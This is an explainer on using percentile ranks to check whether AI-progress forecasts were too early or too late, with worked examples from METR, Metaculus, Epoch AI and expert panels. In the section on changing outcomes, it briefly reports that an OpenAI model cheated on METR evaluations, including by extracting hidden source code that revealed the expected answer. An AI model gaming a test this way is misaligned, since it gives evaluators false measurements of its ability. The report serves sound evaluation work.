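# How to check whether AI progress forecasts were too early or too late

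## What a percentile rank says about a forecast

Researchers, forecasting platforms and private enthusiasts publish forecasts of AI progress, such as the best score on a test by a given date, the year a machine first does some job as well as a person, or the revenue of the leading companies. The more careful forecasters give a spread, a range of values with probabilities attached. An outcome's percentile rank is its position in that spread. If the probabilities are sound, the outcomes of many questions will fall throughout the spreads. Outcomes will bunch at one end if forecasters keep expecting progress too soon or too late.

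In July 2022 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt forecast the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June 2023 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The record at the time was 67.5%. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), Steinhardt leaned towards a median of 83%, meaning he thought a higher score about as likely as a lower one. The result was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) puts this at the 66th percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 66% chance to a lower score. An 80% interval usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so the result was inside his interval, somewhat above the middle. On MATH, a set of contest problems, the result of 69.6% was at his 41st percentile, a little below his median.

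A percentile rank measures how far a forecast missed relative to the forecaster's own stated uncertainty. It has no units, so it can be compared across different kinds of questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers of 421 survey respondents with what happened. Their median forecast for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, was 62%, and the best system reached 82%. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. A miss of 20 percentage points can't be averaged with a miss of $14.4 billion, and whether either miss is large depends on how wide a range of outcomes the forecaster considered plausible.

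### From an outcome to a rank

A forecast's cumulative distribution function, F(x), is the probability that the forecaster gives to the outcome being x or less. It rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. If the outcome is y, its rank is u = F(y). For example, an invented forecast of a test score might be a bell-shaped curve with a median of 80 and an 80% interval from 70 to 90. Then F(70) = 0.10, F(80) = 0.50 and F(90) = 0.90, and a result of 86 has a rank of about 0.78, or the 78th percentile.

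Now suppose the forecaster has the odds exactly right, so that y really is a random draw from F. Pick any p between 0 and 1, and let F⁻¹(p) be the value below which the forecast puts probability p. Then:

u ≤ p exactly when y ≤ F⁻¹(p),

so P(u ≤ p) = P(y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p.

That is what it means for u to be uniform on 0 to 1. A tenth of ranks should fall below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up. The shape of F has dropped out of the result, which is why ranks from a lopsided revenue forecast and a narrow test-score forecast can go into the same pile. (The argument assumes that F rises smoothly. Where outcomes come in lumps, it needs a small repair.)

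Many forecasts consist of simulated outcomes with no curve fitted to them. Suppose the real outcome is exchangeable with m such draws, which means that swapping the labels on the m + 1 numbers would change none of the probabilities. The outcome is then equally likely to take any place in the sorted list, so each place has probability 1/(m + 1). With nine draws, the outcome is higher than all of them one time in ten. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) defines the rank as one plus the number of draws below the outcome, with ties broken at random. A crowd of people who each offer a single guess is a different case, because their guesses weren't drawn from one distribution.

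In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery trace the step from y to F(y), called the "probability integral transform", back at least to Pearson in 1933. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed using it to judge forecasters in 1984, and held that the judgment should rest only on the pairs of forecast and outcome, however the forecasts were made. This suits AI forecasts, because one spread may come from a fitted trend and another, like Steinhardt's, from an hour's discussion in a research group.

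Weather forecasters developed the discrete version in the 1990s. A weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the set of runs is called an "ensemble". Three groups, publishing in 1996 and 1997, independently had the idea of sorting the runs, counting how often the real weather fell at each position among them, and plotting the counts as bars. This plot is called a rank histogram, or a Talagrand diagram after one of its inventors.

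### Making high ranks mean fast progress

Ranks from different questions can be combined only if a high rank means the same thing for every question, so from here on, a high rank always means that progress was faster than forecast.

For test scores, revenues and other quantities that grow with progress, u = F(y) already works. For example, the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecasts METR's time horizon at the end of 2026. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the best AI system completes about half the time. The essay gives a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of around 15 hours, so a final measurement of 15 hours would have a rank of about 20, and one of 24 hours would have a rank of 50.

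For a date forecast, the rank is 1 − F(d), where F(d) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by day d. The subtraction is needed because F(d) is small when an event arrives surprisingly soon, and a high rank should mean fast progress. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a median of 2032 and an 80% interval from the end of 2028 to the end of 2044. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2028, F(d) is 0.10 and the rank is 0.90. If F(d) is uniform, 1 − F(d) is too, so checks for uniformity still work. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives its dates as a median with an 80% interval, and anyone who checked it without subtracting from 1 would get the direction of the error backwards. The same subtraction is needed for error rates, prices and other quantities that fall as the technology improves.

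### Early, late, calibrated and overconfident

An early forecast predicted progress sooner than it came, so its outcomes get low ranks. A late forecast predicted progress later than it came, so its outcomes get high ranks. "Early" and "late" describe the forecast, not the event. They are easy to swap by accident because a forecast is early when the event happens later than predicted.

A forecaster is calibrated if things happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. For forecasts given as spreads, this means the outcomes' percentile ranks should be evenly distributed. An overconfident forecaster gives spreads that are too narrow, so outcomes fall in both tails too often. Here are ten invented, sorted percentile ranks for each kind of forecaster.

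| Forecaster | Ten ranks | Mean | Inside the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 4, 17, 22, 38, 41, 56, 63, 79, 85, 97 | 50 | 8 |
| Early | 2, 5, 9, 12, 18, 24, 31, 37, 52, 70 | 26 | 7 |
| Late | 30, 48, 63, 69, 76, 82, 88, 91, 95, 98 | 74 | 7 |
| Overconfident | 1, 2, 4, 7, 35, 61, 93, 96, 98, 99 | 50 | 2 |

The mean rank identifies the early and late forecasters but not the overconfident one. Counting how many outcomes fall inside the 80% interval reveals the overconfidence, because only two do when about eight should. That count barely reflects the early and late forecasters' errors, so anyone who reports only one of these numbers can overlook a serious fault.

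With hundreds of ranks, one would draw a histogram. Calibrated forecasts give a flat histogram, early forecasts give one that slopes down to the right, late forecasts give one that slopes up, and overconfident forecasts give a U shape. Forecasts with spreads that are too wide give a hump, with too many ranks near the middle.

The calibrated row in the table has exactly one rank in each tenth of the scale, which would happen in only about one in 2,756 sets of ten independent uniform ranks. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's ranks will usually be less evenly spread, so it takes a statistical test to distinguish chance unevenness from a real slope or U shape.

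### What ranks leave open

A single rank proves little. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a rank of 66 or higher on about a third of all questions, so Steinhardt's MMLU result is no sign that he was late. Even a rank of 97 or higher should occur about once in thirty-three questions. Steinhardt also cautions that he was drawing on only two forecasts.

A very extreme rank is harder to dismiss, but it is still ambiguous. Steinhardt had also commissioned forecasts of the same benchmarks on a platform called Hypermind. The 2023 MMLU result was above Hypermind's entire forecast distribution, so its rank is close to 100. The rank alone doesn't show whether the forecasters expected too little progress or made a reasonable guess with too narrow a range around it. One participant recalled, in a comment on Steinhardt's post, that the site had capped how wide a distribution could be. If so, the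 cap may explain part of the miss. But the previous year's results on MATH and MMLU had also landed in the far right tail of Hypermind's forecasts. Three misses out of four on the same side suggest that the forecasts were too late rather than just too narrow, though two benchmarks measured over two years are hardly four separate pieces of evidence.

A calibrated forecast can still be too vague to use, and adding more questions doesn't fix that. Gneiting and colleagues show this with a simulation of 10,000 occasions. Each time, a number μ is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, and the outcome is then drawn from a bell curve centred on μ, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and forecasts the second curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 2. Both get flat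 histograms, and their 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes. But the climatological forecaster's intervals were 4.65 units wide on average, against 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, and gave no information specific to any one occasion. Similarly, someone who forecast the same wide historical spread of yearly gains for every AI benchmark could be calibrated for years without knowing which benchmark was about to improve sharply. Statisticians call the narrowness of a forecast's spread its sharpness, and it has to be checked separately from calibration.

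Worse, errors can cancel, so unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram, as Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. In the version of his example that Gneiting and colleagues simulate, a forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One always aims half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third has the right centre but too wide a spread. The first two together would produce a U-shaped histogram, with too many ranks at both ends, and the third would produce a hump, with too many in the middle. When all three are combined, the bars are so nearly level that the cumulative share of ranks never differs from the ideal by more than 0.0032, even though every forecast was wrong.

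Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, computed the percentile rank of the true value for each question in an AI forecasting tournament. Splitting the questions by category changed the result, because forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of relevant papers. If all the ranks were pooled, the high ranks from the benchmarks would partly offset the low ranks from the rest, and the forecasters would look better than they were on either kind of question. It is therefore worth checking each subject separately before concluding that the ranks are evenly spread.

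Percentile ranks also won't be uniform if someone picked the questions by their outcomes. In *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*, Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) simulated an ideal forecaster and kept only the cases in which the outcome passed a high threshold. The ranks for those cases were badly skewed. Similarly, a reviewer who collects the year's most surprising AI results and then looks up the forecasts for them will find late forecasts, whether or not the forecasters were late in general.

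The best-known accuracy score, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Averaged over many questions, it rewards sharpness as well as calibration. Adding up the Brier scores at every possible threshold of a spread gives the continuous ranked probability score. In the simulation, this is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.78 for the climatological one, a difference the histograms could not show. Squaring removes the direction of the miss. The median respondent in Epoch AI's survey data gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, so the Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Someone who gave 70% to an advance that never came would also score 0.49, even though that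 forecast was too early and the survey's was too late.

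## Choosing the forecasts and fixing the outcomes

Calculating a percentile rank requires one forecast and one outcome, but a checker usually has several of each to choose from. Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions, hosts hundreds of questions about AI. The predictions on each question change while it is open, and some of the test results that settle the questions change afterwards. Each choice of forecast or outcome can change the verdict from "too late" to "too early". A checker who chooses after seeing the ranks can reach almost any result, often without noticing that the choices shaped it.

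### Which questions to include

The safest rule is to take every question a source asked, or every question that someone else labeled in advance. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) starts from all 259 questions in Metaculus's AI category and its separate AI section. When Metaculus staff checked the site's record, they took every resolved question in four AI categories, including 64 yes-or-no questions. The community's average Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.207. An earlier analysis of a smaller subset found a score of 0.237, close to the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time.

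Choosing questions by their outcomes does more damage. In the simulation by Allen, Bhend and colleagues, it skewed even the ideal forecaster's ranks, because outcomes depend partly on luck that no one can foresee. Unusually high outcomes tend to be those that luck pushed up, so most of them lie above the best possible forecast.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how bad this gets by simulating 10,000 occasions. Each outcome is the sum of a foreseeable part, μ, and luck. Both are drawn from bell curves centred on 0, with a variance of 1/3 for μ and 2/3 for luck. A perfect forecaster knows μ and predicts it, while an "extremist" also knows μ but deliberately adds 2.5. Over all occasions, the perfect forecaster misses by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. On the occasions when the outcome exceeds 1.64, roughly the top 5%, the perfect forecaster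 misses by 1.35 on average and the extremist by only 1.16.

In the same setup, the perfect forecaster's median averages y/3 among occasions with outcome y, because only a third of the variance was foreseeable. When y is 2, that median averages 0.67, and the average rank is 92 for the perfect forecaster and 11 for the extremist. Someone who checked only those cases would correctly conclude that the extremist was too early, but would conclude about as firmly that the perfect forecaster was too late.

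*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates the point with supermarket sales. Suppose a shop correctly forecasts the average daily sales r of each item. Items with the same r then sell r on average, so E(s | r) = r, where s is the number sold. Grouping the items by sales instead would make these correct forecasts look biased. For example, every item that sold nothing was over-forecast, because no forecast of average sales can be below zero. Grouping cases by forecast and then looking at the outcomes avoids this problem. AI questions can also be grouped by subject or time to resolution, because a checker knows both before any answer comes in.

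Unresolved questions can introduce the same problem unnoticed. A question about when something will happen can resolve only once it has happened, so the first long-range date questions to resolve are mostly about events that happened quickly, as Dillon noticed. Questions also go unresolved through neglect. The author of many of the AI questions told Dillon that he would settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he had not. If the neglected questions are mostly ones where little happened, the resolved ones will make progress look faster than it was. A check should therefore report how many questions the source asked, how many it resolved and what happened to the rest.

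### Which moment of a changing forecast to use

Dillon used the community's prediction a quarter of the way from a question's opening to its closing, to avoid the late stage when the answer is obvious and the probability is 1% or 99%. Prieto (2023) used the prediction at closing in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Open Philanthropy's analysis of the tournament it had commissioned.

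An invented question shows how much the results can differ between the quarter point and closing. At the quarter point, forecasters expect the best test score by the end of the year to be 60, with an 80% interval from 50 to 70. Several strong models then come out, and by closing the median is 76, with an 80% interval from 73 to 79. The final score is 77. If the forecasts are bell-shaped, that score ranks above the 98th percentile of the quarter-point forecast and at about the 67th percentile of the closing one. The forecasters didn't foresee the jump, but they updated competently after the new models came out.

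Well-calibrated forecasters would get evenly spread ranks at both the quarter point and closing. For everyone else, the quarter point is the harder test, and it better shows whether they anticipated progress. However, participation is thin by then, with a median of only 12 predictions per question in the separate AI section. The closing forecast draws on more people and more information, but it can hide a long-standing error when the question closes just before the answer is known.

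Muehlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, pointed out that quite a lot of the questions in Prieto's tournament had closed more than a year before resolution, which is unusual for the site. He thought it a bit unfair to compare their closing scores with those of other questions and preferred an average over time. Metaculus computes this average by weighting each prediction's score by how long the prediction stood. The two kinds of score can differ a lot. In the comments on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, readers report a Brier score of 0.092 for the community when the site evaluates predictions at resolution, and 0.126 over all times.

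Averaging works for scores but not for ranks, because when a checker averages several ranks from one question, high and low values partly cancel. A calibrated forecaster's averages then bunch near 50, as though the spreads were too wide. It is better to use the rank from one moment per question, then repeat the whole check at another moment. *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (Hobbhahn, 2022) compared the initial and closing predictions on 22 Metaculus questions with the outcomes, which also tests whether forecasters had updated in the right direction.

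If a question closes as soon as its event happens, an early event shortens the time the question is open. The point a quarter of the way through that time then comes earlier, so the outcome affects which forecast is chosen. Using the scheduled closing date to calculate the quarter point avoids this.

### Which way each question points

The checker also has to mark which direction means faster progress. Prieto reversed the ranks for perplexity, a measure of a language model's prediction error. Dillon flipped three yes-or-no questions on which "yes" meant that something had not happened. His numeric scale puts fast progress at 0, so the checker has to reverse his values too. He also treated "safer" as meaning "slower", which a check of pace alone doesn't need to assume.

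For some questions, neither answer clearly points to faster AI progress. The AI categories on Metaculus include questions about laws, export bans and company strategy, and rapid progress might make a given law either more or less likely. Dillon left out four yes-or-no questions as irrelevant, including one on whether a Metaculus AI workshop would double its membership in six weeks.

Questions with a direction but only a weak link to AI are harder to handle. Prieto doubted that the TOP500 list of supercomputers reveals much about AI, since the machines mostly run numerical simulations and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. He also suspected that six-month counts of new papers follow the conference calendar. His pooled ranks showed no detectable bias because benchmark forecasts that were too late offset other forecasts that were too early. Dropping the supercomputer and paper questions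 after seeing that result changes the verdict from "no bias" to "too late". The doubts are reasonable, but someone who hasn't seen the outcomes should decide which questions they apply to. Publishing the result both with and without those questions takes little extra work.

Even a well-chosen question can resolve on a technicality. Dillon found that scores on some benchmarks had barely moved, apparently because nobody had tried to improve them. In another case, a team met the technical requirement but hadn't submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required. A checker should still apply the written terms, because the forecasters saw those terms when they made their predictions.

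Someone has to judge whether a loosely worded milestone has been met. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) made these judgments himself and counted 10 milestones met, compared with the 9 that experts had expected by then. Changing one or two doubtful calls could erase or reverse that difference. The comparison would be more convincing if the judge didn't know the forecasts, or if two judges worked separately.

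### When the outcome changes after the fact

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, estimates them by fitting a curve. It gives a model about 230 tasks and assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled human time t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026 the fitting procedure penalized large β, which METR describes as a mistake, and this made the curves too shallow. For strong models, which succeed at most of the tasks, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

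Suppose a hypothetical forecast has a median of 24 hours and an 80% interval from 12 to 48, and is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. If METR first published 24 hours and then corrected it to 19.2, the outcome would fall from the 50th percentile of the forecast to the 34th. Every other forecast that depended on METR's recent figures would shift in the same direction.

Other defensible choices matter as much. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, METR's estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes with all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes with only the unpublished ones. Surprisingly, counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowers the estimate from 12 hours to 9, because failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve.

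METR (2026) had a worse problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures. The hypothetical forecast gets these ranks under that rule and two others. The last column gives the ranks for a wider forecast with the same median.

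| Cheating attempts count as | METR's estimate | Rank, 80% interval 12–48 hours | Rank, 80% interval 6–96 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 8 | 24 |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 98 | 84 |
| Successes | over 270 hours | over 99.9 | over 98 |

The forecast looks too early under METR's standard rule and too late under the others. A wider spread reduces this disagreement but doesn't remove it. Even under the standard rule the result is uncertain, because the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which corresponds to ranks from below 1 to 83 for the narrower forecast. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. A checker could reasonably report all the ranks, or exclude the question under a rule written beforehand.

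Measurement error this large affects other models too. In a METR note on the method's limits, one of the original study's main authors gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty about human completion times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. On the narrower forecast, a reading of 24 hours could then belong anywhere from rank 6 to rank 94. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasts of the growth rate are much easier to check than forecasts of one model's horizon.

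Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the time scale. He fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Ranks are robust to a stretched scale because they depend only on the order of values, but they are not robust to a re-estimate that changes the outcome and leaves the forecast unchanged.

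The set of tasks changes as well. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, version 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had older figures. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side. METR published its latest update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Someone forecasting METR's year-end measurements in the spring couldn't have known about those tasks.

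A forecast of METR's horizon should be checked against METR's horizon, even though some critics would use a different measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, on OpenAI's internal work, the length of task that AI handles with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. By that measure, the forecasts were too early. Naam's evidence is relevant to whether METR's horizon tracks useful work, and it should be used to check forecasts that made claims about useful work.

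### Repaired and retired benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks can also be unreliable. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix bugs in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, so a system that solved everything correctly might score as low as 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. A forecast that models would score 95% could therefore fail because of faulty tests, and a forecast of 80% could come true because models had memorised answers.

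*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. The corrected version, released in June 2026, has 43 problems in its hardest tier, down from 50. A forecast from 2025 referred to the original set, so the best check uses a score on that set, if anyone recorded one by the forecast's target date. Otherwise, the checker needs results from systems tested on both versions to estimate how a score on one translates into a score on the other.

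### What an audit of the public record found

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked at how well such translations work. He had planned to forecast AI milestones but decided the public data couldn't support the model he wanted, so he audited the data up to 12 August 2026. His record covers 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 with published weights), 12 benchmark versions, and 144 dated events such as releases, results and corrections.

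Costa fitted a straight line to the log horizons of the seven systems tested on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's suite. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. With a slope of 1, horizons would grow by the same factor on both suites. At 1.206, an eightfold rise on the old suite becomes roughly a twelvefold rise on the new one. Suppose someone forecast an eightfold rise, with an 80% interval from fourfold to sixteenfold, and was exactly right on the old suite. If both suites agreed at the starting point, the outcome on the new suite would fall at about the 79th percentile of the forecast. Across the slope's confidence interval, the percentile ranges from 53 to 93.

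Seven systems are too few to determine the size of this effect, and Costa treats the old horizons as exact. He estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 shared systems. The result of comparing MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, depends even more on the method. For the six systems in his data with scores on both, the slope was 0.976 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and 1.312 on raw percentages.

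He also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR. This is a risk for rank checks, because a single change in METR's method could move most of the outcomes together. Only seven systems had both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute, and none of the 35 with published weights had a horizon. These gaps mainly affect forecasts that tie capability to compute. The audit is a preprint by one author, and he calls its 62 systems a sample rather than a census, so the percentages describe only his selection.

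Costa wants forecasters to publish the exact target, the benchmark version, the model's tools and computing budget, the data sources and a fixed plan for checking the forecast later. Whoever checks the forecast can make matching commitments.

### A protocol to write down first

The checker should date and publish these rules before computing any rank.

1. **Questions.** Include every question from a named source and category that was due by a stated date. List the unresolved and excluded ones, with reasons.
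2. **Forecast.** Use the forecast standing a quarter of the way to the scheduled closing date. Repeat the check with the closing forecast, and record how many days each was from resolution.
3. **Direction.** Have someone who hasn't seen the outcomes mark each question "higher is faster", "lower is faster" or "no clear direction". Exclude the last group. Mark weak measures of AI progress, and report results with and without them.
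4. **Outcome.** Follow the question's own resolution terms. Where they are silent, name the publisher and benchmark version, and use the first value published under the publisher's standard method.
5. **Revisions.** Recompute every rank with the latest corrected values as a second result. If a new version replaces a benchmark, convert scores only by a method chosen in advance.
6. **Doubtful outcomes.** If the publisher gives several values or calls a result unreliable, compute a rank for each plausible value. Leave the question out of the main result if those ranks fall on both sides of 50.
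7. **Judgment calls.** Give loosely worded milestones to two people who don't know the forecasts, and report their disagreements.
8. **Groups.** Name in advance the subjects and forecast lengths to examine separately. Never form a group by how surprising the outcomes were.

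## Computing the rank from what forecasters published

How precisely the checker can rank an outcome depends on how much of their predicted distribution the forecasters published. A complete distribution gives an exact percentile rank, and a few quantiles give an approximate one. If many people each published a single guess, the checker can rank the outcome among the guesses, but that rank is usually more extreme than a true percentile rank would be. The checker can't compute a rank from a single number or a scenario.

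### A full distribution

For a forecast published as a curve or as a set of simulated outcomes, the rank is F(y), the share of the forecast below the outcome y. For dates, the rank is 1 − F(d), as before.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, publishes distributions from a simulation model. In late 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets this to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. The chance of a speed-up that large in November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of the group's model distributions from August, so the rank is above 96.

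The outcome is less certain than that rank suggests. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, which reproduces the 1.7, gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4. A speed-up of 1.2 could rank far lower in the same August distribution.

A probability for a yes-or-no question is also a full distribution, with all its weight on two outcomes. The cumulative distribution F jumps at each outcome, so the checker draws the rank at random from the range covered by the jump at the outcome that occurred. If a forecaster gives an advance probability p, the rank is drawn uniformly between 100(1 − p) and 100 if the advance happens, and between 0 and 100(1 − p) if it doesn't. A calibrated forecaster's ranks are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 100.

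In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, alongside the 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, so their ranks lie in the ranges 40–100, 35–100 and 70–100. With ranges this wide, it takes many yes-or-no questions to learn much. Whether the third event happened was also a judgment call. AI Digest, which organised the survey, expected in its interim report *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) that this question would end as "ambiguous" because OpenAI had since rewritten its risk framework.

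### A few quantiles

Many forecasters publish only two or three points of their distribution. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of 339 experts. For most quantities, the institute asks each expert for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, then pools the answers into one distribution. For the share of US ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide in 2027, the pooled quartiles are 2.7%, 7.1% and 20.1%.

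Suppose the share turns out to be 12%. That is between the 50th and 75th percentiles, so the checker has to interpolate. The spacing of the quantiles suggests using a logarithmic scale. They rise by a factor of 2.6 from 2.7 to 7.1 and by a factor of 2.8 from 7.1 to 20.1, so they are almost evenly spaced on that scale. On an ordinary scale, the upper gap is about three times the lower one. Quantiles for revenue, computing power, time horizons and anything else that grows by multiples are also usually closer to evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

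If q₁ and q₂ are the quantiles on either side of the outcome y, and p₁ and p₂ are their percentages, then

rank = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × (log y − log q₁) / (log q₂ − log q₁)

= 50 + 25 × (log 12 − log 7.1) / (log 20.1 − log 7.1)

= 50 + 25 × 0.504 ≈ 63.

Interpolating on an ordinary scale gives 59. The difference is small because the two published quantiles already limit the rank to between 50 and 75, whatever the shape of the curve between them. For test scores close to 100%, the logit scale that Costa used for MMLU is a better choice than either scale.

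If the share turns out to be 30%, the panel's quartiles support only a rank of "above 75". They don't show how the last 25% of probability is spread between 20.1% and 100%, so nearly all of it could lie below 30%, or nearly all above. A bell curve fitted on the logarithmic scale would put 30% at about the 82nd percentile, but that figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Three published quartiles bound an outcome's rank to one of four intervals. A quarter of a calibrated forecaster's outcomes should fall in each interval, and a checker can count them without interpolating. However, these counts don't distinguish a mild surprise from an extreme one.

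Dates have no natural zero, so they must first be converted to time since the forecast was made. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives each author's forecast of when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They call such an AI an "automated coder". The last two columns below show the rank each author would get for two invented arrival dates. Each rank is 100 minus the value interpolated on the logarithm of the months since August 2026.

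| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Rank if it arrives January 2028 | Rank if it arrives January 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 45 | below 10 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 62 | 20 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 75 | 29 |

The scale matters more for Lifland's forecast, because forty years separate his median from his 90th percentile. His rank for 2040 is 29 with logarithms of months but would be 40 with ordinary months. When quantiles are this far apart, reporting the rank on both scales is worthwhile.

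These forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it down, a late arrival would not show that the forecasts were too early.

### Many people's single guesses

When each person gives one number, the checker can find the share of guesses below the outcome, counting any guess equal to the outcome as half. These ties are common because people like round numbers.

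AI Digest collected guesses of this kind about values at the end of 2025, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. All questions were optional, and respondents could add an 80% interval to each guess. Epoch AI gives the medians, the outcomes and the share of those intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | Replies | Median guess | Outcome | Outcome's place among guesses | Own 80% intervals containing it |
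|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 380 | 1.1 | 1.13 | upper half | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 378 | 88% | 80.9% | lower half | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 345 | 62% | 82% | upper half | 70% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 352 | 60% | 72.6% | upper half | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 353 | 40% | 40.7% | upper half | 77% |
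| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 317 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | upper half | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 317 | 2% | 0.625% | lower half | 73% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert baseline scores 1. You can tell from a median only which half of the forecasts an outcome falls in, so you need the individual forecasts to rank it more precisely.

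The last question has no clear direction, since people may worry about technology whether it moves quickly or slowly. On five of the other six, the outcome was above the median guess, though only narrowly on two. The RE-Bench outcome came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, the later respondents started from OpenAI's figure of about 25% for its model o3, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 reached at most 18.7%. Both details suggest that the forecasts were a little later than the table shows.

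Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld outcome of 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6% after publication, which doubled its distance from the median guess from 6.3 points to 12.6. The outcome stayed in the upper half of the guesses, and its rank must be at least as high as before. The article's appendix still discusses the old score, so the 86% in the last column may refer to that score. OSWorld's maintainers also altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web.

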